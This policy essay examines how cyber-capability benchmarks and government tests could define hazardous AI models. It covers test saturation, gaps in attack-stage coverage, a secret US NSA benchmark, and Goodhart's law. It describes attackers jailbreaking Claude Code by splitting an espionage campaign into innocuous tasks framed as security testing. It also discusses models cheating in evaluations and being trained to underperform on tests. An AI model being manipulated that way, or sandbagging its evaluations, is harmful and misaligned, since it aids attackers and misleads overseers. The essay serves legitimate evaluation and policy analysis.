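The best Cybench score in the Shanghai report was 25% in July 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 100% in April 2026. Some of the difference comes from the settings, but the models clearly improved very quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

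AISI's private tests have the same problem. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which take people up to 12 hours, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without it, success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate how long a task a model can handle. The cap is reasonable for tracking progress, but a regulator who wanted to know what an attacker could do would need the results without it.

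A saturated test can still work for a single threshold. A model that scores 100% is clearly above a 50% line, and the test can still show whether a smaller or cheaper model has crossed it. Saturation is a bigger problem when a law has a higher tier for the most dangerous models, because the test may not distinguish between the strongest ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that the released version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two were too close to saturation to show it.

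Developers respond by changing their tests. The cyber section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports capability results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, but not on any CTF suite. All four were among the five capability tests that Anthropic reported for the earlier Claude Opus 5, so readers can compare those two generations with each other, but they can't compare either one with the old Cybench scores.

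AI developers could come to share some of the new tests. One candidate is ExploitGym, which uses 898 now-patched vulnerabilities. Academic researchers led the project, and Anthropic says that security researchers from its own staff, OpenAI and Google contributed. If all three companies reported results with the same settings, those results would be comparable, at least until ExploitGym became saturated too.

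### Testing on real phones and databases

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* has models attack real phones, routers, databases and web services instead of prepared puzzles. The tests run in a controlled setting with the systems' normal defenses in place, and nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. In one challenge, the model starts with control of an ordinary phone app that has no special permissions, and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder. The testers fix the system, the objective, and the model's starting position, tools and budget. The model chooses its own route, and a hidden value proves whether it succeeded.

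Irregular argues that the zero-days models find in widely used software can't replace repeatable measurement, though it accepts that they are strong evidence of ability. These discoveries depend on which software someone chose, when they looked, what tools they had, how they set up the model, and luck. If one developer's model finds five flaws in a neglected image library and another's finds one in Chrome, the counts don't show which model is more dangerous. A flaw might also be in code that attackers can't reach. Once someone publishes a flaw, later models can look it up, so finding it again isn't a fair test.

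This is convincing as an argument about comparison, but less so as a reason for a regulator to ignore individual discoveries. A model that has found and exploited a serious zero-day without help can plainly do so, whatever its benchmark score, so a law could reasonably treat such a discovery as enough to bring the model inside the definition. But the law shouldn't leave a model out because it has made no such discovery, since it may have had harder targets.

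FrontierCyber results are also hard to compare over time, because real systems change. Irregular records each version of the benchmark as a "snapshot," including the software versions, objectives and scoring rules. But it warns that a June run of one model and a September run of another are not comparable, even on the same snapshot. Flaws and attack techniques may have become public in between, which would make the challenges easier. A legislature therefore couldn't write "50% on FrontierCyber" into a law and expect it to mean the same thing a year later.

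The scores also involve more judgment than a CTF score does. Since nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular has to estimate each challenge's difficulty and revise it after seeing how models perform. Experts review partial successes, such as a model that finds a real flaw but can't complete the attack. This makes the test more informative about the strongest models but harder for an outsider to check. An auditor would also need racks of phones and a way to reset them between runs, so few could repeat the test without Irregular's help.

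### What an auditor needs to see

Scores are most comparable when one laboratory tests several developers' models on the same tasks, with the same budgets and at about the same time. Scores that developers publish separately are mostly not comparable. To compare models across years, the laboratory can rerun an older model beside the new one. If the old model does much better than it did last year, the tools or the test have changed, and the new model's score isn't comparable with last year's results. Companies retire old models, so a law would have to make them keep a few available for these reruns.

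Auditing a single score is more achievable, but a percentage and a description of the method aren't enough. The auditor needs:

- The exact version of the model. Epoch AI found that some people had played down Mythos Preview because they had seen results for an early version, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic released.
- The full list of tasks, including any the tester left out. Anthropic's perfect score on 35 Cybench tasks is consistent with anything from 87.5% to 100% on all 40.
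- The result of every attempt and the number of tokens it used. With these, an auditor can recalculate the score for any smaller budget or number of attempts.
- Evidence that each task was solvable in the environment the model actually had, such as a known solution that works there.
- The transcripts of all attempts, including failures and runs that the tester discarded.

Reviewing the transcripts is the hardest part. A test with 400 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the most that the National Cyber Task Bank clause would allow, could produce 8,000 transcripts. At AISI's average of $10 a run, the computing would cost about $80,000, but people would need a very long time to read everything. CAISI recommends using AI tools for the review, since spot checks can miss infrequent cheating, and encourages testers to publish their review methods. AISI's automated monitor may also miss some cases, so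 people would still need to check at least the runs that could change the verdict.

Those runs include failures, but the clause has reviewers check only the tasks that a model solved. This removes false passes but leaves false failures in the score. We can't rely on developers to report them, because a company that wants its model left outside the law has no reason to point out that a broken server made the model fail.

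## What task tests miss and which way the error runs

Two laboratories can agree on a model's score and both misjudge how dangerous the model is, because a score covers only the abilities that people know how to test. Opponents of task-anchored definitions think this error is always in the same direction.

They argue that a test needs a clear sign of success, such as finding a hidden string, and has to finish within hours or days. Such tests miss some of an attacker's most important abilities. An attacker has to stay hidden from people looking for intruders and choose targets, perhaps by working out which small supplier has a login to a power company's network. The attacker may need to keep a campaign going for months while the victim changes passwords and updates software. Serious attackers also tend to work in teams, so a model may matter most for the help it gives people who are already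 skilled.

If a law defines the hazard by CTF scores, a model could improve at all of these abilities without getting closer to the threshold. The opponents add that the gap won't close by itself, because testers find it easier to refine a test that already produces a number than to invent one for an ability nobody knows how to score. Each omission leaves out one way a model could be dangerous, so on this view test-based boundaries systematically understate the risk, even when the testers have elicited the model's best performance.

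Most of this is convincing. The weak point is the claim that an omission can only lower the total.

### Where the tests cluster

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) looked for what tests leave out, using a standard model of a cyberattack as a chain of seven stages. The attacker researches the target (reconnaissance), prepares tools (weaponization), gets them to the target (delivery), uses a flaw to run code (exploitation), secures a lasting foothold (installation), directs the compromised machines from outside (command and control), and steals or destroys something (actions on objectives).

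The Google DeepMind researchers also drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. They concluded that testers had concentrated on exploiting flaws and developing new exploits, and had paid much less attention to avoiding detection, disguising malicious code and keeping access. The attackers wanted help with many things that a hacking challenge would rarely score, such as researching a target organization's staff, writing more persuasive fraudulent emails, and silently installing an Outlook plug-in.

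Rodriguez and colleagues then commissioned 50 new challenges meant to cover the whole attack chain. Even so, of the 32 representative challenges they list, eight concern exploitation and only three concern installation, probably because it is easier to write a good puzzle about a software flaw.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model that was new at the time, solved 40% of the challenges about operational security, which includes staying hidden, and 30% of those about developing malware. It solved only 11% of those about gathering information and 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. This is the problem the opponents fear, because a definition based on exploitation alone would have measured only the model's weakest skill.

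The 40% figure is less alarming than it looks, though. In one challenge, the model had to search a large file system without setting off a detection tool. It succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see how the tool worked but in only 5% when it couldn't, and a real intruder often can't. The groups of challenges were also small. The exact score for exploitation, 6.25%, is one success in 16. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor help significantly with a serious one. Current models are far stronger, so these scores are no guide to what they can do. The scores are still useful because they show that a single model can be several times better at one part of an attack than at another.

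### A missing stage can push the error either way

Suppose an attack has five stages and a test covers three of them. Model A succeeds at each tested stage 90% of the time. If the stages are independent, it gets through all three with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The two untested stages are hiding from the victim's security team and keeping access for a month, and the model manages each only 30% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole attack alone is

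0.73 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.07

The score overstates what the model can do alone by a factor of about ten. When a test leaves out a stage that every attack needs, its score is calculated as if the model always completes that stage.

Model B faces a simpler attack with three stages, all of them tested. It succeeds 90% of the time at two stages but only 10% at the third, so its score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. If a skilled criminal takes over the weak stage and succeeds 90% of the time, the pair complete the attack 73% of the time, so the score badly understates the risk.

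The criminal needn't have been dangerous without the model. Someone who succeeds 90% of the time at that one stage but only 30% of the time at each of the other two would also complete the attack about 8% of the time alone. Together, the person and the model would succeed in nearly three attacks out of four.

| Model | Test score | Who carries out the attack | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
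| A | 73% | The model alone | 7% |
| A | 73% | The model, with a person who does the untested stages at 90% | 59% |
| B | 8% | The model alone | 8% |
| B | 8% | The model, with a person who does the weak stage at 90% | 73% |

A law with a 50% threshold would cover Model A but not Model B. Covering Model A is a false alarm if legislators are worried about models that attack without help, but if they are worried about skilled criminals with an AI assistant, the law misses a hazard by leaving out Model B. The direction of the error depends on which attacker legislators are worried about, so "systematically" is too strong.

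Attackers can often try again, which works in the opponents' favor. If nobody notices a failure and Model A gets five tries at each untested stage, its chance of passing each one rises from 30% to 83%, and its chance of completing the attack alone rises from 7% to 50%. The overstatement is therefore large mainly where a failed attempt has consequences.

The other is that some untested abilities are alternative ways in rather than stages that every attack needs. Suppose a model can break into a company through a software flaw 20% of the time and by tricking an employee 50% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

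1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6

A test that covers only software flaws reports 20%, which is far too low even for a model working alone. In practice, attackers often use other routes. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the GCHQ intelligence agency, for the year to August 2026. Among large organizations, 88% of incidents began when attackers exploited a public-facing application, sent phishing messages, misused valid accounts, or exploited remote services. A test suite about writing exploits measures little of a model's ability to phish or misuse accounts.

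### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known evidence that tests understate risk is an account Anthropic published in November 2025. The company said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

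No test result had marked the model as a serious cyber hazard. Anthropic's scaling policy at the time described dangerous cyber ability in words but set no formal threshold for it, and the company's strictest safeguards were mainly for chemical and biological weapons. The Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 tests put every model below the early-warning line for cyber offense about two months before Anthropic detected the campaign, though they covered an older Claude model.

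This looks a lot like Model B. The tests measured what a model could do alone, but the attackers supplied the judgment it lacked. The NCSC had expected roughly this in May 2025, when it judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The attackers did stay involved, but they had to do much less. Their involvement would probably keep a campaign like this outside the cyber clause in California's SB 53.

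The campaign is weaker evidence of how large the understatement was. Most of the intrusions failed. Anthropic said the model sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details that didn't work, so people had to check its output. The group relied mostly on common hacking tools, and a state agency could presumably have done the same work with more staff. The model added cheap labor and speed. Anthropic is the only source for the 80% to 90% figure, and it sells AI for cyber defense.

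The case doesn't clearly favor written definitions over tests, either. Anthropic's description referred to "destructive" cyberattacks, and espionage usually destroys nothing. Even if that description had been a formal threshold, Anthropic could have argued that the campaign fell outside it.

### Networks where nobody is watching

The main evidence for overstatement comes from the test environments. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

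The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

A small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then stops the intrusion. The attacker would get through all of them unnoticed about 19% of the time (0.95^32), so a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. This may underestimate the attacker, since a model might act more carefully when facing a defender. But some evidence suggests that models are weak at stealth. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, did well on OpenAI's range but failed the exercise in evading detection.

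A failure can mislead testers too. Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network that came before the industrial systems, so its failure wasn't evidence that it was bad at attacking them. According to Epoch AI, AISI has since reported that the version released to defenders finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

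The argument that task tests overstate hazards became weaker in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder range, which has stronger security controls and no planted flaw. Both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

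So one common reason to discount range scores, that the network had been left with an easy way in, no longer explains the strongest models' results, but other reasons remain. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, AISI acknowledged that nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, and that a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended.

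AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling," while the NCSC warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. Both can be right, because a larger budget or better tools might let the models do more than they did in the test, and a good security team might still catch them.

How much a security team helps depends on its speed. The NCSC thought such attacks would probably be detectable, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A company that reviews overnight alerts in the morning could detect the attack only after it had finished. The median cost of a success was $168, so attackers could also afford many attempts that get caught.

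### How far ahead Mythos was

To check whether Mythos Preview's test scores exaggerated its abilities, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single index in June 2026 and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. The released version was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits for known flaws, so the seven-month figure mainly reflects that skill. For discovering flaws in source code, Epoch AI found no public benchmark that leading models hadn't already saturated, so it had to look at what happened when companies used the model on their own software.

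The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase may reflect spending, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in computing credits to organizations using Mythos Preview for defense. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if organizations had spent as much on running them. On curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

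Epoch AI concluded that the gain was large in exploit development but unclear in discovery. The model's advantage in discovery seemed to come more from raising fewer false leads and better judging which flaws were serious. Treating the seven-month lead as a measure of general hacking ability would therefore have overstated how much had changed.

The same evidence also supports the opponents. If older models were already very good at finding flaws, they had a dangerous ability that no good public test was tracking. A definition based on exploit benchmarks would have underrated those models, and partly for that reason it would have exaggerated the jump in April 2026.

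### Recorded flaws and real attacks

Finding a flaw also does not mean that anyone will be harmed by it. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If a definition counted the flaws a model could find, about 99% of them might never hurt anyone.

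That percentage offers limited reassurance, because it held steady while the total number of flaws doubled. On these figures, attackers exploited roughly 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, up from fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The percentage also doesn't measure damage, since attackers can use a single flaw against thousands of companies.

The NCSC's assessments from late 2026 changed as the evidence came in. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). When the agency published its annual review in early November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had still not observed exploitation rising in line with the number of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK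 faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In the review, the agency also expected defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can monitor and change them.

Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statements, since attackers may be using AI for some attacks they would have made anyway. But it makes the absence of a rise a weak argument for calling the tests alarmist.

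In these attacks, the attackers combined freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools changed the speed, thoroughness and cost of the attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expected AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

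Tests of difficult hacking miss this kind of risk almost completely. Suppose a cheap open model can break into only 1% of organizations, all of them careless, and each attempt costs $5. An attacker who tries 10,000 organizations spends $50,000 and gets about 100 victims. The model might still fail every eight-hour challenge in a regulator's test, which measures how hard a task the model can do rather than how many easy ones an attacker can afford.

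It isn't clear that a cyber hazard definition should try to fix this. A definition broad enough to include that model would also wrongly flag many ordinary programming assistants. If anyone can already download the model, duties on its developer come too late to prevent its misuse. The NCSC also says good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, so telling companies to patch their software may work better than regulating the model.

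These attacks were also easy to detect, which fits Model A's weakness. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be designed more for stealth. If they are, the range scores that now overstate the danger from an unaided model would become more accurate, even if the model stayed the same.

The agency takes the most capable models more seriously. In its annual review, it said that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware was highly likely by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). It went further after the Zero Energy results, saying it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's basic security standards, according to KBY Technologies. It also expected openly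 available models to reach similar ability during 2027.

These forecasts deserve some weight because the NCSC sees intelligence and incident reports that outside researchers don't. But part of its job is to persuade companies to spend more on security, which gives it a reason to sound worried. Its judgments also become outdated quickly. The intelligence agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years," according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). By December the NCSC was telling organizations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably obsolete.

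### Do untested abilities rise with tested ones?

Supporters of task-anchored definitions reasonably argue that a test doesn't have to cover every dangerous ability if those abilities tend to improve together. A model that becomes much better at writing exploits has probably also become better at planning, recovering from mistakes and noticing what a security team might see.

AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, those improvements should also help with abilities that nobody tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three sets of tests, one of which includes evasion tasks.

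However, the gains were uneven. On FrontierCyber, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges but only from 15% to 30% on medium ones. The set with the evasion tasks also covers attacks on simulated networks and vulnerability research, so its overall score could rise while performance on evasion stayed the same. The differences between skills in Gemini 2.0 Flash, and between exploit development and discovery in Mythos Preview, are further reasons not to assume that a higher overall score means improvement in every skill.

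A regulator also needs to know that a model just below the threshold on the tested tasks isn't far more capable on the untested ones. A laboratory could check this by giving each of a dozen models two sets of tasks with the same budgets. One set would be ordinary hacking challenges, and the other would cover staying hidden from live defenders, keeping access over several weeks and choosing targets from a realistic list. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would supply part of the second set.

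The models should all come from about the same six months. Almost any two abilities look closely related in a sample that runs from 2023 chatbots to 2026 agents, because everything improved over that period. The sample should also include small models and models specialized for security work, since their abilities are the most likely to be uneven.

If models that score near 50% on the ordinary challenges all score between 35% and 45% on the second set, the supporters are right that the cheaper test is a good substitute. If their second-set scores range from 5% to 80%, the opponents are right, and a regulator who relied on the ordinary challenges would miss dangerous models.

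Measuring how much a model helps human teams requires a separate experiment. Researchers could randomly assign security professionals to work with different models, or with none, and have them attack the same defended network. The results would strengthen the supporters' reply if the models with the best solo scores also helped people the most, and weaken it if a model with a mediocre score, like Model B, helped the most.

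Investigators could also check the definition against real incidents by recording which model the attackers used, what it did and what people had to do for it, then comparing this with the model's earlier scores. If most of the damage came from models that had scored well below the threshold, that would suggest the definition measured the wrong abilities. It would not be conclusive, because attackers also choose models for their price and weak safeguards. There was an early hint of this in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, which a test of sophisticated exploits would not have predicted.

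Even a strong relationship between tested and untested abilities might break down once a law depended on it. Developers currently have no legal reason to separate the two. If duties began at a score of 50% on exploit-writing tasks, a developer could remove examples of exploits from its training data and lower the score to 45%, while the model remained just as good at planning a long campaign or advising a criminal team. The regulator would have to check the relationship again every year or so, and should be suspicious of any new model whose score on the legal test had fallen while its other abilities had not.

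## Publishing the test or keeping it secret

Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to lower its model's score without making the model less dangerous, because doing so requires knowing what the test contains. But secrecy also makes it harder for an honest developer to work out whether the law applies to its model, or to show that a score is wrong. Allowing developers to do these things was among the main reasons for using a test.

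Publishing a test causes problems even when every developer is honest. Models can look up or memorize the solutions to public challenges, and some tasks would also help attackers. A challenge built on a flaw that everyone has patched reveals little, but a realistic copy of a water company's network, with a working route to the pumps, would help someone attack one.

### When a score becomes a target

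Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. He was writing about the money supply, but the idea spread widely as Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A hacking score is evidence of danger because the same skills help a model solve the tasks and attack real systems. A developer can lower the score by removing those skills, which is what the regulator wants. It can also lower the score without removing them, which will often be cheaper. For example, it could train the model on thousands of tasks that resemble the published ones and reward it for giving up. The model might then score 30% on the test and still write exploits for software unlike that in the test.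 A model may also perform below its ability on a test without its developer intending it.

A developer can benefit from a public test without tampering with anything. Suppose a law covers models that solve at least half of 40 tasks, and a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would solve 55% of such tasks in the long run. Any one version has about a 21% chance of scoring below 50% on a fresh set of 40. If the developer can test all ten and release whichever it likes, the chance that at least one scores below the line is

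1 − 0.79^10 ≈ 91%

If only the regulator has the tasks, and it tests only the version the developer submits, the chance stays at 21%. A longer test would reduce both figures.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Car regulators have dealt with this problem the longest. Until 2017, Europe approved new cars using a laboratory test in which a car on rollers followed a fixed schedule of speeds for about 20 minutes. Manufacturers knew the required speed at every second.

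The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from real drivers. New cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. The average official figure fell from roughly 170 grams per kilometer to 120 over that period, a cut of almost 30%. With the gap included, average emissions fell from about 185 grams to 170, a cut of only 8%. Much of the gap was legal, because manufacturers could start the test with a fully charged battery, choose favorable tires, and tune engines for the gentle driving the test required.

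Volkswagen illegally sold diesel cars with software that recognized the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full nitrogen oxide controls only during the test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the company's diesels on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. More careful laboratory testing would not have caught this, because the cars ran the full controls whenever the software detected the test.

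Since September 2017, new car models in Europe have also had to pass a test on public roads, which lasts 90 to 120 minutes. The rules are public and limit conditions such as temperature, altitude and the mix of city and motorway driving. But the route and the traffic vary, so a manufacturer has no fixed driving pattern to design for.

Road measurements are less precise than laboratory ones, so the law allows a stated tolerance. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from a diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometer. At first a car could emit 2.1 times that on the road, or 168 milligrams. The European Union later cut this multiple to 1.43 (114 milligrams) and then to 1.1 (88 milligrams).

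Whoever sets the tolerance has a lot of control over the limit. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor of 2.1 in court, and in 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the European Commission had no power to loosen the limit in this way. A higher court overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to bring the case. An AI law with a tolerance should therefore state the figure itself or specify who may change it.

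An AI regulator could copy much of this by pairing a published test with an unannounced one. But the comparison is limited, because a road test measures the same gas that the law is trying to reduce, while even an unannounced hacking test relies on proxy tasks. Publishing a hacking test could also teach people how to carry out attacks, a risk that emissions tests don't have.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

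The United States chose a secret test. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."

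The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models meet it, or both. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a developer isn't guaranteed to see the assessment of its own model.

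The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure. In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

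An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Trump rejected that version in May, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Under another clause, it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. On paper, a developer can ignore the framework, but if the NSA gets a score wrong, the order gives the developer no way to force a correction.

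### The framework since August

The government finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, a White House official said (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Three days later, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with companies in the process (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

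The public knows about the definition mostly through people who attended or heard about those meetings. They said that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop*, August 4, 2026). A month later, a source told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean."

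If these accounts are right, the definition is a vague standard, even though the order was meant to create a measured threshold. The standard and the threshold may fit together in a way the sources didn't describe, for instance if the NSA tests only models that already look state-of-the-art. "State-of-the-art" is also relative, so a model that could shut down a hospital would drop out of the definition when a stronger one appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

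The White House's AI vetting plan exempts open models, which anyone can download and modify, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the same day that officials had told companies they were considering extending the plan to these models. The framework also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

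Exempting open models makes some sense, because a voluntary American program was unlikely to reach Chinese developers, who make many of the best ones. Dahlkamp and colleagues also note that open models didn't yet match the top US systems. But a check before release matters more for open models, because nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous, whereas a company can switch off a closed model. The exemption also means that an open and a closed model with the same score on the NSA's test would be treated differently.

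Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records in August and sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group then narrowed its request to a few items, including the framework's text and legal basis.

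On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of the records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also cited exemptions for cybersecurity information, confidential business information and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

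Twenty-eight of the records in the index are messages to AI companies, dated from June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model, so the government was using the label more than a month before it finished the framework. OpenAI released its limited preview of GPT-5.6 the day after the earliest message. Some of the messages may concern that model, but the index doesn't include model names.

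Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of November 6. The framework was still secret, and the public still relied on anonymous accounts of its contents.

### What secrecy protects

The government hasn't made a detailed public case for secrecy, but there is a good one. The NSA knows about attack methods and software flaws that nobody has published. A test built from them could be more realistic than any public benchmark, but publishing it would spoil the test and help attackers. A secret test is also much harder to train for. Even a published list of topics could show foreign governments which attacks the United States worries about and which it has overlooked.

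In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) criticizes the framework but agrees that some technical detail should stay classified. The disagreement is mostly about how much detail to classify.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks, weaker for the pass mark, and weakest for the procedure, such as how long a review takes and who can get early access. A developer who knows that the line is at 50% might aim for 49%, but an attacker learns almost nothing from the number. The order requires classification only for the benchmarking process, and officials have already described the framework to a group of companies.

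Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. CAISI found cheating in its own tests by reading the transcripts, and outsiders can spot errors in the Shanghai AI Lab's published tables. A classified test gets far less of this scrutiny. According to De Mooy, within days of the order the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, raised the same reports with the government. If the reports are accurate, the public lost access to new CAISI assessments just as the government was creating a secret source of evidence.

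### A label that developers can't contest

Christopher Koopman, who runs the think tank Abundance Institute, objected on the day of the signing that developers can neither see nor contest the NSA's benchmark. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense, he wrote that they can decline the program but not the label.

The order attaches no penalty to the label, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can no longer treat the program as optional after the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Two weeks after those controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and its chief executive announced this as "bad news." This is decent evidence that companies feel pressure, although it doesn't show that the NSA's label caused any of it. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that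 opposes the administration on many issues, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also objected to a hidden evaluation system.

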